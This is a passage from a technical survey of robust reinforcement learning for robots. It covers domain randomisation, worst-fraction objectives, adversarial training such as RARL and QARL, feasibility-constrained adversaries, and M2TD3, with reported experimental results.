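Setting ranges by hand becomes harder as the number of parameters grows, and good ranges can go out of date. In 2018, OpenAI used hand-set ranges to train a policy that turned a block in a five-fingered robot hand, averaging 18.8 successful rotations in a row. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same policy averaged 4.0 when it was run again after changes to the hardware and the simulator.

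They replaced the hand-set ranges with automatic domain randomisation (ADR), which starts with a single calibrated environment and widens the ranges as the policy improves:

1. The program picks one parameter and fixes it at the upper or lower end of its current range. It draws the other parameters at random and tests the policy.
2. After enough tests at that end, it averages the results. If the average is above a high threshold, the end moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, the end moves inwards.
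3. In the remaining episodes, the program draws all parameters from the current ranges and uses the data for training.

By the end of training on the Rubik's Cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm and its mass from 36 to 158 g. In a separate test with the block, a policy trained on widening ranges improved faster than policies trained on fixed ranges, and policies trained on the widest fixed ranges improved most slowly.

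Automatic domain randomisation (ADR) tests a policy with one parameter at an extreme and the others chosen at random. It tests combinations of many extreme values only by chance, so a policy can pass every test and still fail in the worst environment.

Akkaya and colleagues returned to the block to compare the old ranges with the new ones, running ten trials of each policy on the real hand. They capped each trial at 50 successes.

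| Training | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies differed only in the environments they trained on. The simulated test used the manually set ranges, so it favoured the first policy, which scored slightly higher in simulation but failed on the real hand. A high average score across simulated environments is weak evidence of real-world performance if those environments do not resemble the real one.

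The Rubik's Cube was a harder test. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy carried out the moves. Each trial used the same scramble, which required 26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. Over ten trials, the best policy averaged 26.8 of these 43 moves. It completed at least half in six trials and all 43 in two. A policy trained with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8. The best results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When cameras supplied the angles, the average fell to 12.8 and no trial completed all 43 moves.

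Two successes in ten trials leave the true success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. The effect of wider ranges is also hard to separate from that of scale, because the project accumulated roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. The best policy trained for months, during which the team also improved the simulator and the network.

ADR cannot vary an effect that the simulator does not include. To imitate such effects, Akkaya and colleagues mixed the policy's actions with those of a second network, whose weights they drew at random for each episode. They did not train this network to make the policy fail, so the objective remained an average over disturbances.

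### Policies that adapt within an episode

As the first section showed, a policy with memory can do better under static uncertainty by identifying its environment. In the friction example, a walking policy that recognised the floor could behave like B on low friction and like A otherwise. Its returns would approach 500, 900 and 1000, minus whatever it lost while identifying the floor. Without that loss, it would match B's worst case and beat both policies' averages.

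Randomised training encourages a policy to identify its environment, because doing so raises its average return. Peng and colleagues gave the simulator's true parameters to the critic, which is used only in training, but not to the policy. The policy therefore had to infer the dynamics from past states and actions. On the real arm, it succeeded 89% of the time, against 67% for the policy without memory. That gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so the hardware evidence for memory is weaker than the evidence for randomisation.

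Akkaya and colleagues found clearer signs of adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials, each consisting of up to 50 flips of the cube. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. They counted only trials that reached 50 flips, because trials in difficult environments would otherwise have ended early and lowered the average time for later flips even without adaptation. Erasing the policy's memory partway through a trial made the policy slow again for a while. They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of an episode and later exceeded 80%. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50–60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly.

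These results weaken the case for a single cautious policy, because a policy that can identify its environment needs to be cautious only until it has done so. It still has to avoid disastrous failures before then. In the simulated trials, the hand was most likely to drop the cube during the first few flips. Dropping a cube does little harm, but an early failure by an aircraft controller could destroy the aircraft. Adaptation also works less well when conditions change suddenly. When a joint broke during a trial, the policy improved afterwards but never quite matched its performance in trials where the joint had been broken from the start.

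### From the average to the worst fraction

Between the average and the worst case lies a family of objectives that count only the worst part of the distribution. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, used one called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, it is the mean return over the worst $\epsilon$ of environments:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\big[R(\pi,P)\,\big|\,R(\pi,P)\le y_\epsilon\big],$$

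where $y_\epsilon$ is the return that the policy fails to exceed in exactly that fraction of environments. With $\epsilon=1$, the formula gives the average-case return. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, it approaches the lowest return over the environments that $\mu$ can produce.

In the friction example with equal weights, A is better at $\epsilon=1$ and B is better at $\epsilon=1/3$, where only the low-friction cases count. A becomes better than B when $\epsilon$ rises above about $0.62$, where the worst fraction for A includes all of the low-friction cases and most of the normal-friction ones.

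EPOpt makes a small change to DR. In each round, the program draws 240 environments and runs one episode in each, then updates the policy using only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of the episodes. Discarding good episodes from the start made learning unstable, so the experiments on different values of $\epsilon$ used 100 rounds of ordinary DR, then 100 with the chosen $\epsilon$. The procedure only approximates the formula because it ranks single episodes rather than expected returns, so an unlucky episode in an easy environment can count among the worst.

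Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on robots simulated in MuJoCo. For Hopper, they varied the torso's mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, then measured returns over a grid of these parameters.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, no randomisation | 1710 | 414 | 352 |
| $\epsilon=1$ (ordinary DR) | 3224 | 1354 | 1198 |
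| $\epsilon=0.5$ | 3122 | 1196 | 984 |
| $\epsilon=0.2$ | 3097 | 1833 | 1527 |
| $\epsilon=0.1$ | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |
| $\epsilon=0.05$ | 2889 | 2633 | 1662 |

Ordinary DR achieved nearly twice the mean return of training in one environment. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. However, $\epsilon=0.5$ did worse than ordinary DR on all three measures. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the mean further and barely improved the 5th percentile, possibly because each update then used only 12 episodes, which makes the gradient noisy. Reaching the true worst case by shrinking $\epsilon$ would require far more episodes per update, because training samples bad environments only by chance.

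EPOpt can also revise the distribution. After each episode in the target environment, it gives more weight to parameters that explain the observed motion. Starting from a distribution centred far from the target, it found a good Hopper policy after 11 target episodes, whereas standard RL from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. But the target was another simulation, so the experiment does not show how well the revision works on a real robot.

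### Whether randomisation is enough

Randomisation is one of several remedies for the sim-to-real gap on legged robots. Chen and colleagues' 2026 overview also lists explicit models of motors and delays, which researchers applied to four-legged robots in 2018, and online adaptation to changing dynamics. They report that work on whole-body humanoid control addresses these problems too, but that many of the approaches suit one task and deal with one source of mismatch. The success rates from the arm and the hand do not carry over directly to legged robots. An 11% failure rate is tolerable when failure means a misplaced puck, but a humanoid that falls may damage itself or its surroundings.

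There is a good case for using DR alone. It works with any standard algorithm, and policies trained with it have succeeded on real robots without further training. According to Chen and colleagues' comparison of how robust methods are built, DR needs episodes in altered environments but not a trained adversary or a learned model of the dynamics. If the policy has memory, DR can also avoid some of the caution that leads Nikulski and colleagues to reject worst-case objectives. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Akkaya and colleagues tested a policy trained for the worst case on the same robot, so their results don't show whether such a policy would have done better.

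The main weakness of domain randomisation is that the result depends on the designer's choices. The block policy failed on the real hand because nobody had retuned its ranges for the new hardware. ADR sets the ranges automatically, but people still choose which parameters to randomise and the thresholds for widening their ranges. Even with perfect ranges, a high average guarantees little about the worst case. If returns run from 0 to 1000, a policy that averages 950 could score 0 in 5% of environments.

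## RARL: training against an opponent that pushes the robot

Domain randomisation exposes a policy to bad conditions only by chance. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a second policy, the adversary, to search for them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original version, in which the adversary pushes a simulated robot at chosen points on its body while the robot's own policy learns its task.

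### Model errors as forces

The method relies on the idea from robust control that an error in the model can have the same effect as an extra force. Suppose the simulated robot weighs 10 kg and the real one 11 kg. Gravity pulls the real robot down with about 9.8 newtons (N) more force, and when the robot accelerates forward at 2 m/s², the extra kilogram has the same effect as a 2 N force pushing it backward. If the friction coefficient is 0.6 instead of 0.5, friction on a sliding 10 kg robot increases by about 9.8 N. A policy that could withstand any push of up to 15 N at the right points on the robot's body would cope with either error.

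The designer can therefore define the uncertainty set by choosing where the adversary may push and how hard, without listing every parameter that might be wrong. Pinto and colleagues consider listing them all infeasible.

The adversary can choose a new force at every step, so RARL trains for dynamic uncertainty. The adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choice in another, which makes the uncertainty set $s$-rectangular. A robot that weighs 11 kg keeps that weight throughout an episode, but the adversary can make it effectively heavy at one step and light at the next. The policy may therefore become more cautious than a fixed error requires.

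### The training loop

At each time step, both policies observe the same state. The robot's policy $\pi$ chooses the torques $a_t$, the adversary's policy $\nu$ chooses the forces $b_t$, and the simulator applies both. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, so the two play a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big].$$

The two policies take turns to learn:

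1. The program gives both policies random initial weights.
2. It freezes the adversary, runs a batch of episodes and updates the robot's policy to raise the return. It repeats this for a set number of updates.
3. It freezes the robot's policy, runs new episodes and updates the adversary to lower the return, again for a set number of updates.
4. It goes back to step 2 until training ends.

The adversary has to keep learning because the robot's policy could otherwise adapt to one fixed pattern of pushes. The limit on the adversary's force works somewhat like the fraction $\epsilon$ in EPOpt, because a stronger adversary makes training concentrate on worse outcomes. RARL becomes ordinary RL when the limit is zero. If the limit is very high, learning becomes unstable, and a strong enough adversary can always stop the robot from completing its task.

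The adversaries learned sensible tactics. In InvertedPendulum, when the cart was still and the pole had begun to tilt, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole up. In Hopper, the adversary pushed against the robot's motion while it was in the air and reduced the foot's grip on the ground.

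### What the first experiments found

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. RARL also used TRPO to train both players. The tasks were InvertedPendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Swimmer, in which a robot made of three links moves through a thick fluid. They trained 50 policies per task with each method, using different seeds, for 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum and 500 on the others. The table gives the return of each method's best policy, with its standard deviation, when nothing pushes the robot.

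| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker, and about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. The best of 50 policies is weak evidence of how reliably a method works, but RARL's average over all 50 was better on all four tasks. Surprisingly, training against pushes helped even when there were none, possibly because the adversary forces the robot to try a wider range of movements.

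To test robustness to pushes, Pinto and colleagues next froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies withstood these adversaries better than TRPO's did, as expected, since RARL's had trained against similar ones.

The tests with changed physics are more informative. The researchers varied the mass of the pendulum (4.89 in training) and of the torsos of HalfCheetah (6.36), Hopper and Walker (both 3.53). Separately, they varied the friction of the walking robots. They plotted the results as curves without listing the scores. TRPO's returns fell sharply when friction differed from its training value, while RARL's fell less. RARL's policies also performed better with changed masses. When mass and friction changed together in Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL had the higher return for most combinations. The researchers left out Swimmer because neither change affects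 it much.

In Hopper and Walker, the adversary pushed only the feet during training, but the test changed the mass of the torso. The robustness therefore carried over to a different kind of error. However, no theory guarantees this transfer, because pushes on the feet cannot fully reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. The experiments did not compare RARL with domain randomisation, EPOpt or a version of RARL that used random pushes. They show that RARL improved on training in one undisturbed environment, but not that a learned adversary is better than random variation.

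### Why alternating training can fail

The solution of a zero-sum game is a saddle point. If the robot chooses $x$ to raise the return $f$ and the adversary chooses $y$ to lower it, the pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is a saddle point when

$$f(x,y^*)\ \le\ f(x^*,y^*)\ \le\ f(x^*,y)\qquad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Neither player can then gain by changing only its own choice, so the pair is also a Nash equilibrium. Alternating updates may never reach it. For example, let $f(x,y)=xy$, where $x$ is how far the robot leans to the left, $y$ is the strength of a wind from the left, and negative values stand for the right. The robot gains by leaning into the wind, and the adversary gains by reversing the wind. The saddle point is $(0,0)$, where the robot is upright and the air is still.

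With a step size of 1, each round replaces $x$ by $x+y$ and then $y$ by $y-x$. Starting from $(1,0)$, the players move through

$$(1,-1),\ (0,-1),\ (-1,0),\ (-1,1),\ (0,1),\ (1,0),$$

and are back where they started. A smaller step size $\eta$ doesn't help, because $x^2+\eta xy+y^2$ stays constant and keeps the players on an ellipse around the saddle point. Each update is a sensible reply to the opponent's current choice, but the two players only chase each other.

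A game may also have no saddle point. Suppose $x$ and $y$ lie between $-1$ and 1 and the robot receives $(x-y)^2$. The adversary can match any fixed $x$ and reduce the return to 0. If the robot picks $-1$ or 1 with equal probability, the adversary's best reply is $y=0$, and the return is 1. A probability distribution over choices is called a mixed strategy. When the choices are neural network weights, a saddle point is not guaranteed, because the return is a complicated function of the weights.

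In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied RARL in a much simpler setting, linear-quadratic control. The next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and the disturbance, and the cost is a sum of squares. Engineers have long had direct methods for such problems, but RARL can be unstable on them, according to Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*.

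A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let $d$ be the robot's distance from its target, $u$ its correction and $w$ the adversary's push, so that the next distance is $d-u+w$. The robot's loss at each step is $d^2+u^2-3w^2$, where the last term penalises the adversary for pushing. If the robot always corrects the full distance, $u=d$, its total loss cannot exceed $2d_0^2$, where $d_0$ is the initial distance. If it corrects only half, the adversary can push by $w=d/2$ and keep the distance constant. Each step then adds $d_0^2/2$ to the loss, so the total grows without limit. Training that starts with the weaker controller can therefore fail during the adversary's turn, even though a safe controller exists.

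### Mixed strategies and populations

Over the cycle of six rounds, the lean and the wind both average zero, which is the saddle point. Taking past strategies into account can therefore help even when the latest ones keep changing. Since averaging the weights of neural networks isn't useful, one can instead keep several policies and choose among them at random.

Kamalaruban and colleagues took a related approach in 2020 with MixedNE-LD, which searches for a mixed strategy by adding random noise to each gradient step (Langevin dynamics). The weights keep moving among good solutions instead of settling on one, so training samples from a distribution of policies and can escape poor local solutions.

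*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky et al., 2020) introduced RAP, which addresses overfitting to a single adversary. RAP trains several adversaries from different starting weights and picks one at random to act against the robot, so the policy has to handle all of them rather than just one.

Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) tested RARL and RAP in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained each for 1,000 episodes, then froze the policies and trained a new adversary against each one. Both methods did poorly in the worst case. In InvertedPendulum, RAP had learned to balance the pole despite its training adversaries, but failed against the new one. A thousand episodes is little data for these algorithms, so the results reflect how quickly they learn more than how well they eventually perform.

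After 200 episodes of training, only Curi and colleagues' own method, RH-UCRL, could balance the pole against a new adversary. It learns a model of the dynamics and tracks where that model is uncertain. The robot's policy plans with the dynamics that are most favourable for the robot and still fit the data, and the adversary plans with the least favourable, so both explore where the model is uncertain. However, the method must apply the adversary's disturbances to the real system during training, which could damage a robot.

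### A leader and a follower

RARL treats the players as if they moved at the same time. In practice, the designer fixes the policy first and the robot meets the environment afterwards. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) model this order in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower replies. The robot is the leader, so its update takes into account how the adversary's best reply $y^*(x)$ will change:

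$$\frac{d}{dx}f(x,y^*(x))=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}+\frac{dy^*}{dx}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}.$$

Suppose the adversary in the earlier example incurs a penalty of $y^2/2$ for using wind $y$, so that $f=xy+y^2/2$. The adversary's best reply to a lean of $x$ is $y=-x$. An ordinary gradient step moves the robot in the direction of the current wind, $y$, whereas the Stackelberg step moves it by a positive multiple of $-x$, which is towards upright regardless of the wind. The Stackelberg step needs second derivatives, which are slow to compute for large networks.

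Huang and colleagues also changed what the adversary tries to achieve. They train a third policy, called the oracle, to find the best return $V^*$ that is possible in the adversary's current environment. The adversary then maximises

$$-\beta R+(1-\beta)V^*,$$

where $R$ is the robot's return and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta=1$, this is the usual worst case. With $\beta=0.5$, the adversary maximises regret, the gap between the best possible return and the robot's. An environment in which even the oracle fails is then no use to the adversary.

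In one test, a car had to merge onto a motorway while the adversary controlled another car. The worst-case adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane completely, and the merging car learned nothing useful after that. With $\beta=0.5$, the merging car learned to merge and then move quickly to a free lane. In a second test, the adversary delayed the commands of a simulated moon lander. Setting $\beta$ to 0.4 or 0.5 worked well. Values of 0.6 and 1 made the policy too cautious, and a value of 0 did not make it robust. These results come from five seeds and two small tasks, and much of the benefit may come from the changed objective, which no longer maximises the worst-case return.

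### Adversaries that improve gradually

An expert adversary can overwhelm a robot that has just started to learn. Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that a braking policy learned more slowly when its adversary interfered too early, so they first trained the policy without one. A curriculum introduces the adversary gradually.

Reddi and colleagues control how well the adversary plays, not how hard it can push. In their method, QARL, the adversary chooses a push $b$ in state $s$ with probability

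$$\nu(b\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\!\big(-J(s,b)/\tau\big),$$

where $J(s,b)$ is the return that the robot would still obtain and $\tau$ is called the temperature. Suppose one push would leave the robot with a return of 0 and another with 10. At a temperature of 100, the adversary chooses the more harmful push 52% of the time, at 10 it does so 73% of the time, and at 1 almost always. Economists call this bounded rationality. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it only as long as the robot's return stays above a set threshold, so the game gradually approaches the one in RARL.

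They tested the method on 15 MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds. The table gives percentage changes relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, trained without an adversary. For the adversarial methods, performance is the return against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. Robustness is the return without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction change.

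| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT (force limit rises on a fixed schedule) | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum (force limit rises as the robot improves) | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

QARL was the only method that improved both measures. The force curriculum used a similar automatic schedule but did much worse, which suggests that starting with an adversary that plays badly works better than starting with one that pushes weakly. Reddi and colleagues say the other methods lost performance because the strong forces in these tests hindered learning. In a separate maze task, a four-legged robot had to cross an area where the adversary blew wind from the side. The robot trained with RARL failed, but the one trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and could withstand wind four times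 as strong as in training.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACER, a method that builds on QARL and addresses two further faults. The first is that an adversary may keep knocking the robot over, and a robot lying on the ground learns little about walking. RACER therefore reduces the adversary's reward whenever the robot is in a risky state, such as when its torso is too low.

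The second fault is in the critics. SAC trains two of them and uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimating returns. Under attack, their predictions can differ widely. If one critic predicts 100 and the other 60, training uses 60, which may be much too low. RACER adds a penalty for large differences, scaled to the size of the predictions.

The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five seeds, again against a newly trained adversary.

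| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, but five seeds are too few to establish gains of this size. On Hopper-Stand, the standard deviation is as large as the mean. QARL also has no clear advantage over RARL here. In another test, Wu and colleagues varied the critic penalty's weight. Weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 raised average robustness on all four tasks, but the intermediate weight, 0.001, lowered it on all four. Chance differences between seeds could easily produce this pattern.

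### An adversary that shares the motors

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced a different kind of adversary in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019). In their noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary does not push the robot from outside but interferes with its commands. The robot executes a mixture of the two players' actions,

$$a_t^{\text{executed}}=(1-\alpha)\,a_t+\alpha\,b_t,$$

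where $\alpha$ sets the adversary's share. If $\alpha=0.1$, the policy commands a torque of 1 and the adversary chooses $-1$, the motor delivers 0.8.

The designer doesn't have to choose where the adversary pushes, and the simulator doesn't need a way to apply outside forces. The mixture is a natural model of worn or badly calibrated motors. But the adversary acts only through the motors, so it can't reproduce every change in the environment. For example, it can make a joint move weakly, but it can't lift a foot off the ground as a gust of wind might, unless a motor can do so.

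Curi and colleagues also ran tests in which the adversary and the robot share the same set of actions. A policy trained without an adversary had a good average return in these tests, but its return dropped sharply in the worst case. Simple adversarial methods did better than they had against outside forces. Curi and colleagues suggest that, with shared actions, the robot's own exploration may be enough for both policies to learn. The RRLS benchmark later scored RARL and NR-MDP on the same tasks. M2TD3 gives the adversary control of physical parameters instead of forces or actions.

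### Impossible conditions

A worst-case adversary will make the task impossible if it can, and the robot then learns nothing about difficult conditions in which it could have succeeded. Pinto and colleagues avoid this by limiting the adversary's force, and Wang and colleagues by starting the car in front at a safe braking distance. Such limits are harder to set when the adversary controls many parameters or the layout of a whole warehouse.

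Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) propose a general solution in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. The designer chooses a return $\lambda$, and an environment counts as feasible if some policy can achieve at least that return in it. Their method, FARR, changes the game's payoff to

$$U(\pi,\omega)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if } \max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P_\omega)<\lambda,\\ R(\pi,P_\omega) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

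The adversary is trained to minimise $U$, so a large constant $C$ penalises it for choosing an infeasible environment. If $C$ is higher than any possible return, an infeasible environment is always a worse choice than a feasible one. Lanier and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policies are then also equilibrium policies of a game restricted to feasible environments. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which environments are feasible.

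The simplest test of FARR is a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal somewhere on a 5 × 5 grid, possibly in the lava. The agent loses 1 point for each step until it finds the goal, for up to 20 steps, and loses 15 points if it enters the lava. An ordinary worst-case adversary always puts the goal in the lava. The agent then learns to enter the lava at once, because losing 15 points is better than losing 20 by searching a platform that doesn't contain the goal. Domain randomisation leads to the same behaviour because most of the possible goals are in the lava. With $\lambda=-10$, FARR excludes goals in the lava, and the agent learns to search the platform.

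The same problem appeared in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, where the adversary chose the distribution of random sideways forces of up to 100 units on the torso. The ordinary worst-case adversary chose forces that made progress almost impossible, so learning failed. FARR generally achieved the highest worst-case return over the feasible environments, though in a few cases, such as Hopper with the highest threshold, domain randomisation and regret did about as well. Maximising regret avoids unsolvable tasks, but it selects environments where the robot falls furthest short of the best possible return, which may not be those where its return is lowest.

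Lanier and colleagues replaced RARL's alternating updates with an algorithm that keeps every policy and environment it has produced, calculates the best mixed strategy for each side, and then trains a new policy against the adversary's mixture. When they instead trained the players continuously against each other on the lava task, the strategies cycled, and the worst-case return over feasible goals never rose above −9.

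FARR needs a lot of computation because it trains a separate policy for each candidate environment to check whether that environment is feasible. It also finds new environments by random search, which would become slow with many parameters. The MuJoCo experiments, with only two parameters, took roughly 72 hours each. The designer still has to choose $\lambda$, although one threshold may be easier to set than limits on dozens of parameters.

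FARR also tests whether each environment is feasible separately, using a policy trained for that environment alone. On the lava platform, an agent that knows where the goal is can reach it in a few steps, but an agent that doesn't know has to search. A single policy may therefore be unable to achieve $\lambda$ in every environment, even if each is feasible.

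## M2TD3: searching for the worst physical parameters during training

Tanabe and colleagues introduced M2TD3 in 2022. The name is short for max-min TD3, and the method extends the actor-critic algorithm TD3. M2TD3 learns how the return depends on each parameter and follows the gradient towards environments where the return is lower, whereas FARR searches for difficult environments at random.

M2TD3 is designed for static uncertainty. The designer has a simulator with adjustable parameters $\omega$ and knows a range for each one. The real environment matches some unknown point within these ranges. In training, the program can set the simulator to any point in the uncertainty set $\Omega$ at the start of each episode. The policy takes only the current state as input, so it has to work without access to $\omega$.

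### How TD3 learns

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced TD3 as an improvement on the earlier algorithm DDPG. In both, the actor is a network $\pi$ that gives one action for each state. The critic is a network $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The program stores every transition in a replay buffer and trains both networks on random batches from the buffer, so each transition can be used many times.

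The critic learns partly from its own predictions. If action $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the program moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$. It then changes the actor's weights to raise the critic's prediction.

This procedure tends to overestimate returns. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's error on each is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The policy prefers the action with the higher prediction, and the higher of the two averages 10.5. The extra 0.5 then enters the targets for earlier states. Like SAC, TD3 counters this by training two critics and using the lower prediction in the target:

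$$y=r+\gamma\min_{j=1,2}Q'_j\big(s',\pi'(s')+\varepsilon\big).$$

The result may be too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful, because the policy avoids actions with low predicted values and so does not spread the error.

The other changes keep the target steady. The primes mark slowly changing copies of the networks, and the small random noise $\varepsilon$ helps the critic give similar values to similar actions. Actor updates are "delayed", with one for every two critic updates, so that the critic can reduce its errors first. How much each part matters depends on the task. Without the lower-of-two rule, the average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on Ant but rose slightly on HalfCheetah.

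### A critic that takes the physical parameters as input

M2TD3 gives the critic a third input, the parameters of the environment. Its predictions should satisfy

$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega)\big],$$

where $r_\omega$ is the reward in environment $\omega$ and $s'$ follows that environment's dynamics. A single network can then predict the policy's return in every environment in the set. It can also estimate how the return would change with the parameters. If the critic predicts 900 at a friction of 0.5 and 850 at 0.4, the search moves towards lower friction without running any new episodes.

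Peng and colleagues also gave the true parameters to a critic, but only to help it learn under domain randomisation (DR), whereas M2TD3 uses these parameters to find the worst environment.

The same $\omega$ appears on both sides of the equation, which corresponds to static uncertainty. M3DDPG, an earlier method for training several agents at once, has a critic with the same inputs but takes a new minimum over the parameters at the next state:

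$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\omega'\in\Omega}Q(s',\pi(s'),\omega')\Big].$$

In the earlier two-bridge example, M3DDPG's critic would let the wind change between bridges and predict a return of 80, while M2TD3's critic would predict the correct worst-case return of 90.

Tanabe and colleagues describe M2TD3 as a static method, and the equation for its critic supports this. But Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson describe it as solving the dynamic problem, as does the RRLS paper by Zouitine and colleagues.

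### The training loop

Training repeats the following steps.

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws $\omega$ from a sampling distribution and sets the simulator to it.
2. At each time step, it runs the policy with some added noise and stores the state, action, reward, next state and $\omega$.
3. It draws 100 stored transitions and updates the two critics as in TD3. It also adds a little noise to $\omega$ in the target, so that similar environments get similar predictions.
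4. At every second step, it updates the policy and the current guess at the worst parameters, $\hat\omega$.

For the last step, the program takes the states $s_1,\dots,s_M$ from the batch and replaces their recorded parameters with $\hat\omega$. The average prediction is

$$J(\theta,\hat\omega)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}Q\big(s_i,\pi_\theta(s_i),\hat\omega\big).$$

It moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$, and moves $\hat\omega$ in the direction that lowers it.

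Tanabe and colleagues prefer these small, simultaneous steps to RARL's alternating training, which can diverge as well as cycle. Their example is the game $f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+cxy$, in which the robot again chooses $x$ and the adversary $y$. With $c=4$, the best replies are $x=2y$ and $y=-2x$. Starting from $y=1$, alternating best replies give $x=2$, $y=-4$, $x=-8$ and $y=16$, moving further from the saddle point at zero each time, while small simultaneous steps converge to it.

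However, simultaneous steps do not always converge. In the earlier game $f(x,y)=xy$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the saddle point by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, so the players spiral outwards.

### Several candidates for the worst case

A single guess at the worst parameters can also mislead training. Suppose a robot chooses a gait $x$ between $-1$ and 1, the floor has a property $\omega$ in the same range, and the return is $-(x-\omega)^2$. The most robust gait is $x=0$, which has a worst-case return of $-1$ at either end of the range. If the guess $\hat\omega$ starts just above $x$, it moves up to 1 and the policy moves there too. The policy then has a return of 0 at $\omega=1$ but $-4$ at $\omega=-1$. If a disturbance moves $\hat\omega$ away from 1, it may continue to $-1$, and the policy would again move with it.

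This game has two local minima for the adversary, one at each end, and no saddle point. When there is a candidate at each end, the policy improves against whichever is currently worse and settles near $x=0$.

M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates. At each update, it finds the one with the lowest average prediction, improves the policy against it and moves only that candidate.

Extra candidates are useful only if they cover different parts of the set. The program replaces a candidate with a random point in $\Omega$ if it comes within 0.1 of another candidate, or if the program has selected it as the worst in no more than 5% of recent updates. These selection frequencies change faster after a short episode, because an early end suggests that the program has just tried a bad environment.

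The candidates also influence which parameter values the program uses to collect data. For the first 100,000 steps, it draws $\omega$ uniformly from $\Omega$. After that, it picks a candidate with probability proportional to how often that candidate has recently been the worst, and adds random noise. The noise starts wide and shrinks to a tenth of its initial scale by halfway through training. Sampling widely trains the critic on the whole set, and sampling near the candidates makes the stored states more relevant to the suspected worst case.

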